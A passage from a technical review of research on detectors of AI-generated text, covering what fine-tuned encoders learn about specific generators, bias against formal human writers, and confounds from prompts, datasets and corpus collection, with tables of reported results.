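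These small losses don't prove that structure is more robust than wording, because Madler's 27 style features also lost only one point, from 88.1 to 87.1. The argument needs a comparison with ModernBERT and the 144 surface features on the rewritten texts, which neither paper reports. The models were also told to fix the prose, and in Madler's test they were told to keep every claim. The structural features would face a much harder test if a user asked for a looser structure, or if a company trained its next model to stop announcing its thesis.

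The feature values also depend on the language model that answers the questions. In *StoryScope*, Gemini 3 Flash scored all the stories, including the sixth of them that it wrote. If its successor applies "morally ambiguous" a little differently, the values will change even for old texts, just as perplexity changes with the reference model. Formatting can also affect the answers. Madler rescored some posts after changing only their titles and layout, and removed 11 structural features whose answers changed too much.

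Both teams have commercial ties to the subject. Madler runs Sitefire, which sells a product for making web content more visible in AI search, and both people who checked the scoring model's answers are affiliated with the company. Google and the detection company Pangram gave Russell and colleagues credits for running the models. One co-author works at Google DeepMind, and 404 Media reports that Russell is an intern at Pangram. Madler has published his code and questions but shares the answers for individual posts only on request, for non-commercial research, because his product depends on them. Russell and colleagues have released the feature values for their stories, so other researchers could train a classifier on the values from four of the models and test it on those from the fifth without generating new text.

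## Experiments on what text detectors learn about particular generators

When two chatbots answer the same question, a trained classifier can usually identify which one wrote each answer from patterns in their writing. Researchers have looked for traces of these patterns inside fine-tuned detectors and tried several ways to remove them.

### How recognisable each generator is

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 responses per generator to classify responses by source, then tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. A fine-tuned BERT reached 91.1%. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy on four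 sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

Much of the evidence is in the choice of words. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of every response, accuracy fell only to 88.9%. A logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs reached 85.5%. When they replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only headers, lists, bold type and similar formatting, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time.

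Sun and colleagues rewrote the responses and trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% on responses paraphrased by GPT-4o mini, 91.8% on responses translated into Chinese and 58.1% on summaries. These results show that traces of the original generator survive rewriting, but not whether a classifier trained on the original responses would still find them.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, ran that test on descriptions of financial risk by seven models. A classifier based on word counts identified the right model for 98.7% of the original texts. Without retraining, its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Guessing would give 14%. A fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa fell from 96.0% to 9.4% on the same style rewrites. When Armstrong added rewritten texts to the training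 data, a classifier based on character sequences identified the source more than 99% of the time. The two studies are therefore compatible, because rewritten text still contains enough information to identify its source, but classifiers trained only on originals often miss it.

In Armstrong's data, telling AI text from human text was much easier than identifying the generator. AUROC stayed above 0.9999 after every kind of rewrite, including those that hid the source. A text can lose most of the marks of its generator and still be recognisably AI-written. But this figure probably overstates how well the classifier detects AI writing. The human texts were paragraphs copied from annual reports and the AI texts were summaries, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the type of document. The rewriter was also a language model, so it may have added its own signs of AI writing.

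Generators can also pass their writing patterns on to other models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before fine-tuning but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. They also trained a classifier on several models but not Grok, then had it attribute Grok's responses to one of those models. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. A detector trained on ChatGPT might therefore work on a newer model because that model has picked up ChatGPT's writing patterns. The detector would appear to have learned a signal that generators share, until a developer changed the newer model's training data.

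### What fine-tuning adds to an encoder

There were no human texts in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, so they can't reveal whether detectors use these habits. Smirnov's split between inherited and added knowledge helps to answer that question. He starts with an encoder that has never seen a labelled AI text, averages its vectors for a set of AI texts and for a set of human texts, and takes the direction from one average to the other:

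$$d = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{h}_{\text{human}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{h}_{\text{human}} \rVert}$$

He calls $d$ the class axis. The position of a text along it is $s(x) = h(x) \cdot d$, and whatever remains of the vector is at right angles to the axis:

$$h(x) = s(x)\,d + r(x)$$

Suppose vectors had two entries instead of 768, with human texts averaging (1, 2) and AI texts (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the axis (0.6, 0.8). Human texts then average 2.2 along the axis and AI texts 7.2. A text at (2, 4) has a position of 4.4, slightly nearer the human average. Its remainder is (−0.64, 0.48), which contains no information about its position along the axis.

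Smirnov splits a fine-tuned detector in the same way, into an inherited component that follows the original encoder's axis and a residual that fine-tuning added. On generators absent from training, the inherited component alone gave an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the encoder and the test. The residual gave 0.55 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Even that may overstate what fine-tuning added, since the method removes only what a linear formula can predict from the original encoder, and the residual could still contain some inherited information.

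The residual also holds the detector's information about which generator wrote a text. Smirnov used it to pick the right generator out of 11 and succeeded about 26% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Position along the axis was only about 1.4 times as good as guessing, no better than a random direction would be. This is the most direct evidence that a fine-tuned encoder learns the patterns of particular generators and that this learning does not transfer to new ones.

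The inherited component also transferred better than the residual outside English prose. For Chinese texts, the inherited component had an AUROC of 0.825 on a new generator, and the residual had 0.648. For Python code, the figures were 0.994 and 0.73. The residual did better than chance in both cases, so it is too strong to say in general that it "does not transfer".

### Whether the inherited signal is typicality

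Smirnov interprets the axis as typicality, and some of his experiments support this. As the sampling temperature rose and the generator's output became less predictable, the detector's average score for AI text fell from 0.92 to 0.07. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native English writers, which makes them more predictable, raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the effect on writing that was already fluent.

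He then compared AI and human texts with the same internal typicality, so that a detector could no longer use it to separate them. AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while detection of familiar generators stayed at 0.99. The transferable signal therefore seems to lie along this direction. Matching the texts on perplexity under a separate language model lowered AUROC only to 0.83, but it should have fallen much further if the signal were simply predictability.

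Smirnov attributes the difference to external perplexity being a poor proxy for the encoder's own measure. That may be right, but it makes the interpretation hard to test, because the internal measure comes from the same encoder whose behaviour it is supposed to explain. The frozen probe's scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the external measure, and matching on internal typicality did not produce the same collapse in Chinese or code. There is better evidence that the signal is inherited than that it is only typicality.

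The inherited signal transfers between older generators, but it may fail on newer ones or against a different kind of human writing. On commercial models from 2025, the untrained ELECTRA axis gave an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.31 against New York Times journalism, which means that the journalism usually looked more like AI than the AI texts did. The human texts had changed as well as the generators, from the mostly informal answers used to define the axis to professional prose.

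### What 25 labels can and can't do

If most of what transfers is already in the encoder, a frozen probe should do nearly as well as a fine-tuned detector. Smirnov trained both on the same data and tested them on new generators, where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.752 and the fine-tuned detector reached 0.831. The probe therefore achieved 76% of the fine-tuned detector's improvement over guessing. Fine-tuning did better on four of the five architectures he compared, so it adds something that transfers.

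In another comparison, a probe trained on about 25 labelled texts per class scored 0.893 and one trained on 50 scored 0.929, while the fine-tuned detector scored 0.831. An appendix calls the probes' labels "target labels", which appears to mean that they came from the generators in the test. Without such labels, probes scored below fine-tuning on every architecture in that appendix.

A few examples from the new generator can help a classifier more than thousands from old ones, because the classifier can adjust to the new text directly. But these examples don't make a frozen probe better at detecting a generator it has never seen.

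### The cost to formal writers

Formal human prose is predictable too, and Smirnov found that the component that transfers also flags it. Ideally, a detector would compare how likely a text is to come from an AI with how likely it is to come from a person:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}$$

A score based on predictability only approximates how likely an AI would be to write a text, and it ignores how likely a human would be to write the same text. A careful essay may be quite likely to come from either, which should make the evidence weak, but the score makes it look like AI.

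If this explanation is right, scores that partly correct for what human text is like should be less biased against formal writers. Smirnov compared pairs of formal and informal human texts. One score, based on how highly a language model ranks each word, rated the formal text as more AI-like in 91% of pairs. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of alternative wordings, did so in only 33%.

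The damage depends heavily on the cut-off, and catching new generators usually requires a lower one. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of new generators' texts, Smirnov's ELECTRA detector also flagged 69% of formal human texts from another collection, compared with 13% within the same domain. These false positives result from domain shift, but a developer who lowers the cut-off to catch a new generator will make them worse.

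Switching from text representations to explicit counts won't necessarily stop a detector from flagging formal human writing. A detector based on counts of character sequences, with no perplexity measure, reached an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out data but still flagged 90% of New York Times articles at its own cut-off. Unlike the neural detectors, it did not rate high-temperature AI text as more human than formal essays, so its false positives may have a different cause.

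Smirnov also compared 56 deployed detectors and found a rank correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and performance on new generators. He left out 20 detectors that were weak on both. Removing such cases makes a correlation more negative, and can create one where none exists, so this figure probably overstates the trade-off.

### How far the impossibility claim goes

Smirnov concludes from these results that no method can remove the harm to formal writers and still detect unseen generators. The table shows some of the methods he tried. Its rows use different encoders, human texts and cut-offs, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

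| What he changed | Formal human texts flagged | Performance on new generators |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted the typicality axis from a finished detector | 5.5% to 4.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Erased typicality with LEACE | Up by 10.7 points | Almost unchanged |
| Trained for rules that hold across generators | 4.6% to 4.0% on ELECTRA | Held on ELECTRA, collapsed on RoBERTa |
| Penalised the link between score and typicality | 40% to 98% on RoBERTa | 0.89 to 0.04 |
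| Trained with an adversarial penalty | 21% to 32% of journalism | 0.76 to 0.16 |

LEACE edits the vectors so that the classes it is given have the same average, which prevents any linear classifier from telling them apart. It erased the axis almost completely, but formal writers fared worse. The penalties failed because they ruined detection. An appendix reports the drop to 0.04 as an AUROC. If that is correct, the detector still separates the classes almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse, so the information is still there.

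Part of Smirnov's argument is a proof that recalibration can't lower the share of formal essays beyond the cut-off without making the detector miss more AI texts. The proof assumes that a human text's score depends only on its position along the typicality axis, so any cut-off on the score is also a cut-off on the axis. Requiring a 90% detection rate fixes that cut-off, and therefore the share of formal essays beyond it.

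The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is weakest for unseen generators. A single direction was enough to reproduce the detector's performance on familiar data, but unfamiliar data required between three and ten. Smirnov also writes that the more general claim, that removing the dependence on typicality by any method must hurt transfer, is not a theorem, and he gives his own method of subtracting the axis as a counterexample.

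His appendices contain further exceptions. On all three encoders, adding a few dozen formal human texts to a frozen probe's training data removed the bias without reducing detection of new generators. With a new cut-off, a detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 16% of journalism instead of 61% and still caught 90% of AI texts.

These fixes have limits. In another test, labelling some of the student essays cut the share of them flagged from 68% to 42%, but labelling only texts by non-native writers raised that share to 72%. A school would need examples from each group of writers it wants to protect, which is a serious burden. The experiments support the claim that these methods did not solve the problem for small encoders without examples of the formal writing in question, which is much weaker than the claim that the problem can't be solved.

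### Removing parts of the representation

An older remedy is to delete the parts of the vector that hold misleading information. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) used frozen encoders with a logistic regression classifier and tried three kinds of deletion. They set some of the vector's entries to zero, switched off some of the encoder's attention heads, or used LEACE to erase a grammatical property such as the top-level structure of a sentence. They then trained a new classifier on what was left.

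The table gives balanced accuracy for detectors trained on one generator's text and tested on another's. One dataset covers five generators, including GPT-3.5 and BLOOMz, while the other covers only GPT-4o and an older GPT-3.5 model.

| Deletion | RoBERTa, five generators | RoBERTa, two generators | BERT, two generators | Phi-2, two generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 71.0% | 81.9% | 92.3% |
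| All attention heads in layer 4 | 83.7% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| Top-level sentence structure | 83.1% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 91.5% |
| Selected attention heads | 80.0% | 79.3% | 81.0% | |
| Selected vector entries | 82.6% | 71.9% | 88.0% | 89.9% |

The largest gain for RoBERTa, from 71.0% to 79.3%, came from deleting selected attention heads. But Kuznetsov and colleagues chose those heads using texts from both generators, including the one that was meant to be unseen. On the five-generator dataset, the same choice of heads lowered accuracy. The gain for BERT has a similar problem, because the researchers picked the entries using two of the three domains. Deletions chosen without the test data changed the results by a point or two in most cases.

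The choice of encoder mattered more than the deletions. Phi-2, a larger model that generates text, started at 92.3% accuracy, and no deletion raised it. Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this to differences in how encoders and text-generating models arrange information, with encoders storing separate properties in separate entries.

Deleting the selected entries from BERT's vector made sentence length and top-level sentence structure harder to recover from it. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 44.1% for length and from 60.7% to 36.7% for structure. Many hand-built features measure sentence length and syntax, yet in this dataset the detector transferred better after the deletion. The texts in the dataset differed a lot in length, so this may not hold elsewhere.

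### Separating generator information during training

A developer can also try to keep information about the generator out of the detector during training, instead of deleting it afterwards. Pu and colleagues do this with two branches, one to detect whether a text is AI-written and one to identify its generator.

BERT first turns the text into a vector, and each branch uses an information bottleneck to compress the vector into a smaller code. The code is a probability distribution with a mean and a variance, and a penalty grows as it moves away from a default that is the same for every text. Storing information about a particular text raises the penalty, so a branch should keep only what helps with its own task.

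The detection and generator codes may still overlap, so the next step shifts and rescales the detection code of one text using the generator code of another, and trains the detector to give the right answer anyway. Finally, the method freezes the classifier at the end of each branch and adjusts the codes so that each one works with its own classifier but fails with the other. It makes a code fail by reversing the sign of the gradient from the other classifier, so that each step worsens that classifier's predictions instead of improving them.

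Pu and colleagues tested this on seven families of generators from MAGE, a public benchmark, leaving out one family at a time. Humans wrote half of the texts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. PECOLA, a competing detector, uses contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place texts of the same class close together.

| Family left out | BERT | PECOLA | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
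| GPT | 78.6% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 78.3% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 83.9% | 97.2% |

The two-branch detector did best on every family, averaging 88.1% against 84.3% for BERT and 80.6% for PECOLA. The paper's headline gain of 24.2 points is over Fast-DetectGPT on GLM, where plain BERT was only 1.7 points behind the two-branch detector. The gains on the difficult families are more useful, but 68.9% on FLAN-T5 is still too low for most uses.

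It is less certain that separating the generator's habits caused the improvement. Pu and colleagues added the components one by one. Splitting the network into two branches raised accuracy by 1.1 points on FLAN-T5 and 1.6 on OPT, while the bottleneck added 3.2 and 3.4 points. A bottleneck discards information of every kind, so it could help just by leaving the detector less to overfit. Together, mixing the codes and the final step added another 3.7 and 2.0 points.

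Pu and colleagues' results are consistent with Smirnov's, although adversarial training had opposite effects in the two studies. Smirnov tried to remove typicality, which transfers, and detection of new generators collapsed. Pu and colleagues tried to remove the generator's identity, which Smirnov located in the part that transfers badly, and detection improved a little.

### Training on many generators

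A simpler approach is to vary the training data. Pu and colleagues held out OPT and FLAN-T5, trained detectors on two to five of the other families, and kept the number of training texts at 12,000. The table gives accuracy on the family named in each row.

| Detector and test family | 2 training families | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, OPT | 72.8% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| Two branches, OPT | 73.1% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
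| BERT, FLAN-T5 | 51.2% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| Two branches, FLAN-T5 | 54.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% |

Training on five generator families instead of two improved BERT by 5 to 7 points and the two-branch detector by about 10. With two families, the two-branch design gained almost nothing on OPT, probably because a detector trained on too few generators can't learn which patterns vary between them. A detector based on clustering did no better with five families than with two.

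Pu and colleagues kept the number of training texts fixed, so their experiment can't test their conclusion that variety matters more than number. Each added model family also had its own style, and some of the improvement may come from adding one that happened to resemble OPT or FLAN-T5. Repeating the test with different combinations of families would help settle this.

The opposite strategy is to train a separate detector for each generator. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, built 21 such detectors, most of which used the target model itself as the encoder. They call this fine-tuning, but they trained only the final layer, so the detectors are probes on frozen encoders. Half of each detector's training data came from its target model, and the other half mixed human texts with the output of the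 other models. To do well, a detector had to learn to distinguish its target's text from other AI text as well as from human text.

In one experiment, a text counted as AI-written if any of the 21 detectors flagged it. This combination classified 71.3% of texts correctly, while the best single detector, trained on all 21 generators together, classified 99.6% of tokens correctly. Counting texts in one case and tokens in the other doesn't explain so large a gap. A combination of six detectors, covering five model families and one commercial model, reached 80.6%.

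The combined detectors missed very little AI text, but their published figures imply that the set of 21 wrongly flagged about 61% of human texts and the set of six about 38%. Small error rates add up quickly when one detector's flag is enough to label a text as AI. If 21 detectors made independent mistakes, each would need to flag only about 4.5% of human texts for the group to flag 61%. A different cut-off wouldn't fix this for the larger set, whose AUROC was only 0.791.

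Gromadzki and colleagues tested on the same 21 generators they trained on, so neither figure measures transfer to new generators. But their experiment shows that learning each generator's patterns is a poor way to recognise human writing, even when all the generators were seen in training.

### Adjusting a detector with a few examples

Once a new model is public, a developer can generate a few texts with it in minutes. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use such texts without retraining the encoder. They first train a DeBERTa encoder with a contrastive loss:

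$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of one text, $z_j^{+}$ is the vector of another text from the same class, and the sum runs over the texts that the first text is compared with. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much weight the loss gives to the most similar texts. The loss is low when texts of the same class are close together and texts of different classes are further apart.

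The method then averages the vectors of the human texts and the AI texts separately to get a centre for each class. To adapt it to a new model, the researchers generate about 25 texts with that model and update only the AI centre. This raised the share of texts that the detector caught from 65% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 78% for Claude 3.5.

The figures before the update are the held-out result for contrastive training, and they are unimpressive. The figures after it are incomplete because Sandhan and colleagues don't report how many human texts the adapted detector flagged. If a new model's texts are closer to human writing, moving the AI centre towards them will also put more human texts close enough to it to be flagged. The test should have included human answers to similar questions.

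Contrastive training can also fail almost completely when the domain changes. After training on RAID, a large benchmark with 11 generators, the detector was 97.8% accurate on a collection of academic abstracts but caught only 4% of the AI texts in M4. An ordinary BERT detector caught 59%. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the failure to M4's longer and more informal texts. An encoder trained to group each class tightly may not place texts unlike its training data in the right class.

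A few examples may help a detector recognize only texts written under the same prompt, and a teacher doesn't know which prompt a student used. Sandhan et al. and Smirnov both adapted their detectors to known models, but neither reports whether 25 texts written under one prompt help detect the same model's texts under another.

### Cues that text representations and hand-built features share

A list of hand-built counts could replace a text detector that relied entirely on habits that are easy to name, such as em dashes and stock phrases. *SV-Detect* tests whether such counts could replace its own detector, which passes each text through a frozen language model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, and averages the token vectors at every layer. At each layer, a logistic regression finds the direction that best separates human from AI texts. The detector scores how closely a text's vector points in that direction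 and feeds the scores, one per layer, into a final logistic regression.

The detector transfers well between generators. On the DetectRL benchmark, the researchers trained it on text from one of GPT-3.5, Claude, PaLM-2 and Llama 2, then tested it on text from the others. Its average F1 was above 92 out of 100 for every test model, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa's score dropped more. All four generators are older models, but the result is further evidence that a frozen language model contains a signal that several generators share.

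*SV-Detect* also tried computing its detector's directions as the difference between the average AI vector and the average human vector, which is how Smirnov defines his class axis. When the domain changed, those directions did much worse than the ones from logistic regression, and in the worst cases they were close to guessing. The difference between the averages can reflect any difference between the two sets of texts, such as topic, whether or not it helps to separate them. Some of the weakness of Smirnov's frozen axis on newer models may therefore come from the way he computes it.

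To see which words a direction corresponds to, the researchers passed it through the last part of the language model, which normally converts a vector into scores for the next word. They did this with four language models. "Utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" were on the AI side for all four, while casual words such as "anyway" and "basically" tended to be on the human side.

They then built a detector from explicit counts of similar cues in wording, punctuation and formatting, and of phrases left over from prompts. The table shows this detector's AUROC and how much the full detector improves on it.

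| Benchmark | Explicit counts alone | Added by the full detector |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 0.76–0.82 | 0.13–0.24 |
| DetectRL | 0.88–0.91 | 0.09–0.12 |

The explicit counts work well, and several of the most heavily weighted ones, such as em dashes and formal connectives, match what the researchers found in the directions. The two kinds of feature draw on some of the same cues, but this overlap is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose the counts after looking at the directions.

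A longer list of hand-built features might have closed much of the gap between the two detectors, so the gap doesn't measure what such features are unable to capture. The list has no features for syntax, vocabulary diversity or perplexity, and on familiar data the larger feature set that Baidya and colleagues built did as well as any encoder. The AUROC figures also don't show how much the two detectors agree about individual texts. The researchers could have tested this by trying to predict the full detector's scores from the counts.

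*SV-Detect* tests the explicit counts only on familiar data, which is its main omission on the question of new generators. On a new model, the counts might fail while the signal they don't capture still works. The reverse is also possible, since that signal may include subtler habits of the training generators. Training the counts on one of DetectRL's four models and testing them on the other three would show which is the case, and the data for that test already exist.

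## Studies that separate a new generator from other changes in the data

A detector may miss a new model's texts for reasons other than the change of model. The new test set often also has different prompts, lengths, layouts and human texts, and any of these can lower accuracy. To find the cause, a study has to change one factor at a time.

### A grid of models, prompts and datasets

Xia and colleagues took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: paper abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to questions. They had seven open models write a counterpart to every human text under each of six kinds of prompt, producing 504,000 AI texts. The simplest prompt gave little more than a title and a length. Others included three human examples or had the model criticise and revise its own draft.

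To remove easy cues, the researchers also deleted openings such as "Certainly!", section titles, bullet points and asterisks from the AI texts, and links, emojis and dates from the human ones. They controlled length by stating a character count in the prompts. This is a weaker control than the matching Baidya and colleagues used, because models often miss a requested length and one of the prompts for abstracts contains no length instruction.

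One study fine-tuned a separate XLM-RoBERTa and a separate DeBERTa on every combination of model, prompt and dataset, then tested each detector with only one of the three changed. Accuracy was nearly perfect when nothing changed. Among the prompts, the one with three human examples lowered accuracy the most, to between 80% and 89%. Most changes of model had a smaller effect, although detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Changing the dataset caused the largest drop. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%.

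So a new type of text was a bigger problem for these text detectors than a new model. But in 8 of the 42 pairings of different models, the new model was closely related to the one the detector was trained on. Three of the seven models are sizes of Qwen2.5, and the DeepSeek model is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained further.

### What the correlations can explain

Xia and colleagues then used 80 hand-built features to look for the reasons behind these losses. For each feature, they calculated the gap between the human average and the AI average in the training data, and subtracted the same gap in the test data:

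$$\Delta_f = \big(f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}}\big)_{\text{train}} - \big(f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}}\big)_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in the human texts, 4% in the training generator's texts and 1% in the new generator's. The gap between human and generated text is 2 percentage points in training and 5 in the test, so the shift is −3. The researchers correlated these shifts with accuracy across all the pairings and ignored whether the correlation was positive or negative.

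Testing 80 features will turn up some correlations by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. The table gives the results for DeBERTa, then RoBERTa.

| What changed | Accuracies per detector type | Strongest correlation | Features that survive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,008 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 2 / 3 |
| Model | 196 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 15 / 28 |
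| Dataset | 112 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0 / 0 |

At least 15 features remain significant across models, but none do across datasets. The strongest across models are past-tense verbs for DeBERTa and the pronoun "it" for RoBERTa. The researchers suggest that the losses between datasets come from a broad change in the texts, in which no single cue dominates.

A simpler reason that no features survived across datasets is that there were fewer accuracies to correlate. With 1,008 accuracies, a feature can survive with a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. With 112, it needs about 0.32. The share of passive verbs failed across datasets even though its correlation reached 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation. The number of surviving features is therefore a poor guide to how much the features matter in each setting.

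Even the significant results are less certain than they look, because the 196 accuracies across models come from only 28 sets of AI texts and each detector contributes seven of the accuracies. Treating the accuracies as independent overstates the significance of chance patterns, and the Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this.

The formula also cannot detect a feature's effect when transfer is equally poor in both directions, because swapping the training and test generators reverses the sign of the shift. Suppose two detectors are each trained on a different generator, and each is 99% accurate on its own generator and 70% accurate on the other. The feature's shift is 0 in the two tests on familiar generators, and +3 and −3 in the two tests on unfamiliar ones. The correlation is then exactly zero, even if this feature caused the whole loss.

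Xia and colleagues acknowledge that none of these correlations identifies a cause. Llama's texts differ from Qwen's and Solar's in many ways, and any feature on which Llama stands out will tend to correlate with poor transfer to Llama. The detector might use the past tense itself, or it might use a more narrative style that the past tense accompanies. Researchers could test this by changing only the tense of Llama's texts and checking whether the detector's scores change.

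### Features that record how a corpus was collected

Hand-built features can also pick up traces of how researchers collected the texts. Kirichenko studied this with 1,882 Russian texts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 1,079 of them for 45 writing tasks. Each model received a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief and one telling it to avoid typical features of AI text. The other 803 are human texts published before 2022, including news, fiction, scientific papers and marketing articles.

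He trained logistic regressions on different inputs and tested them on groups of texts left out of training, such as all texts from one model, genre or topic. The table gives median results over these tests.

| Input | AUROC | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hand-built features | 0.9973 | 3.8% |
| Four structural features only | 0.9775 | 1.2% |
| Name of the source only | 1.0000 | 100% |
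| Text length only | 0.4364 | 63% |

The four structural features measure how often markup occurs and how much of the text is in headings, lists and tables. They separate human from AI text almost as well as the full feature set. But the human texts came from web pages and PDF files, while the AI texts came directly from the models. Layout therefore reflects how a text was collected as well as who wrote it, much as paragraph count did in the COLING detector.

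No source supplied both human and AI texts, so the source name alone ranks the texts perfectly. Given only the source name, the classifier labeled every human text from an unfamiliar platform as AI at a threshold of 0.5. The corpus therefore can't show how much of the 22 features' performance comes from authorship and how much from the source.

This problem can make transfer to new generators look better than it is. When Kirichenko left out one of the four models, the classifier with 22 features still had an AUROC between 0.990 and 1.000. Leaving out the marketing articles lowered AUROC to 0.943, and the classifier flagged 31% of the human texts. The left-out model's texts had entered the corpus in the same way as the other AI texts, so a classifier that had learned only to recognise how the texts were collected would also have scored well when a model was left out.

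Kirichenko's main comparison used only model-written texts. He paired texts by the same model on the same task, one from the neutral brief and one from the brief to avoid AI features, and scored them with an index of hand-built features whose weights he had fixed in advance. The instruction to avoid AI features lowered the score by 1.8 points out of 100, so it seemed to make the writing slightly more human. Because the index is a weighted sum, he could split this change exactly. The structural features lowered the score by 3.4 points and the others raised it by 1.7. An index without structural features rose by 2.0 points, so by that measure the instruction seemed to make the writing less human.

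The trained classifier gives weaker support. Its average score fell by 0.094 with all 22 features. Without the structural features, it rose by 0.017, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison also covered only marketing articles. Still, the index shows that hand-built features can give opposite results for a new prompt depending on whether they include layout.

A change in preprocessing can have the same effect as a new generator. In one test, Kirichenko removed the bold markers from a Nemotron article. The complete text after cleaning was identical, at 14,485 characters, but his software no longer recognised some bold lines as headings and moved them into the prose, and the count of bold passages fell from 76 to zero. In six versions of the classifier, the estimated probability that the article was AI-written fell from at least 0.97 to less than 0.24. This is an extreme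 case, since removing markup reversed only about 2% of decisions on average, but it shows that developers need to process old and new texts with the same software.

He also argues that the classifier learned to treat repeated sentences as human because faulty text extraction had duplicated passages in some human texts. Copying sentences within a text did push decisions towards "human" by raising the variation in similarity between neighbouring sentences. But human texts generally score higher on that feature, and only 17 of the 803 contained many repeats, so extraction errors can hardly explain the difference across the whole corpus.

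### The same model with a different task

Text detectors can also learn layout. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text generated for tasks that Wikipedia editors give language models. These include writing a paragraph from supplied sources, continuing a human paragraph, summarising an article and making a biased sentence neutral. Most earlier benchmarks used generic requests, such as asking for an article on a given subject.

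Four ready-made detectors were over 93% accurate on generic Wikipedia articles by GPT-4o but only 47% to 73% accurate on the texts it wrote for the editing tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of DeBERTa, on one kind of text and tested it on others. It averaged 89.7% across the task texts and generic articles, news and reviews when trained on English text from the editing tasks, but reached at most 73.3% on the task texts when trained on any of the generic collections. GPT-4o wrote all the AI texts in these comparisons, so a newer model can't have caused the failure.

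Some of the drop to 73.3% was unavoidable, because text written under tight constraints is closer to what a person would write. But most of it seems to have come from what the detector learned on generic text, since mDeBERTa is about 90% accurate on the two tasks in this transfer test, opening paragraphs and summaries, when it is trained on them. The comparison is rough because the 90% figure is an average over six generators.

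Quaremba and colleagues looked for these cues with SHAP. The detector trained on generic Wikipedia articles relied heavily on "==" and "#". Wikipedia marks section headings with "==" and chatbots often mark them with "#", so the detector may have learned to tell two formatting systems apart. It would lose this evidence on a single paragraph, which has no section headings. The detector trained on the editing tasks gave more weight to meaningful words.

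SHAP shows which tokens influenced the detector, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would improve without them. The researchers could have measured that by deleting all section markup, retraining on the generic articles and repeating the test. The experiment rules out a new model as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the human texts also changed from whole articles to paragraphs and summaries.

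Training on more tasks may be the better remedy, since training on one editing task didn't prepare the detector for the others. In English, a detector trained on summaries averaged 72.1% on the other tasks, and one trained on opening paragraphs averaged 60.5%. Detectors trained on continued paragraphs or neutralised sentences did little better than guessing.

### Personal style and reversed scores

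A model that imitates a particular writer can reverse a detector's ranking. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, used two kinds of imitation. For literature, they took excerpts by seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain, and trained three small models further on each author's other work. For blogs, they gave larger models one to three posts by the same blogger as examples. In both cases, the model continued a human text from its first 30 tokens.

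They mainly tested detectors that rely on a reference model's predictions and need no labelled training texts. The table gives AUROC for three of them. Log-likelihood measures how predictable the text is. Entropy here is the reference model's average uncertainty about the next token, not word entropy.

| Human texts | Generator | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
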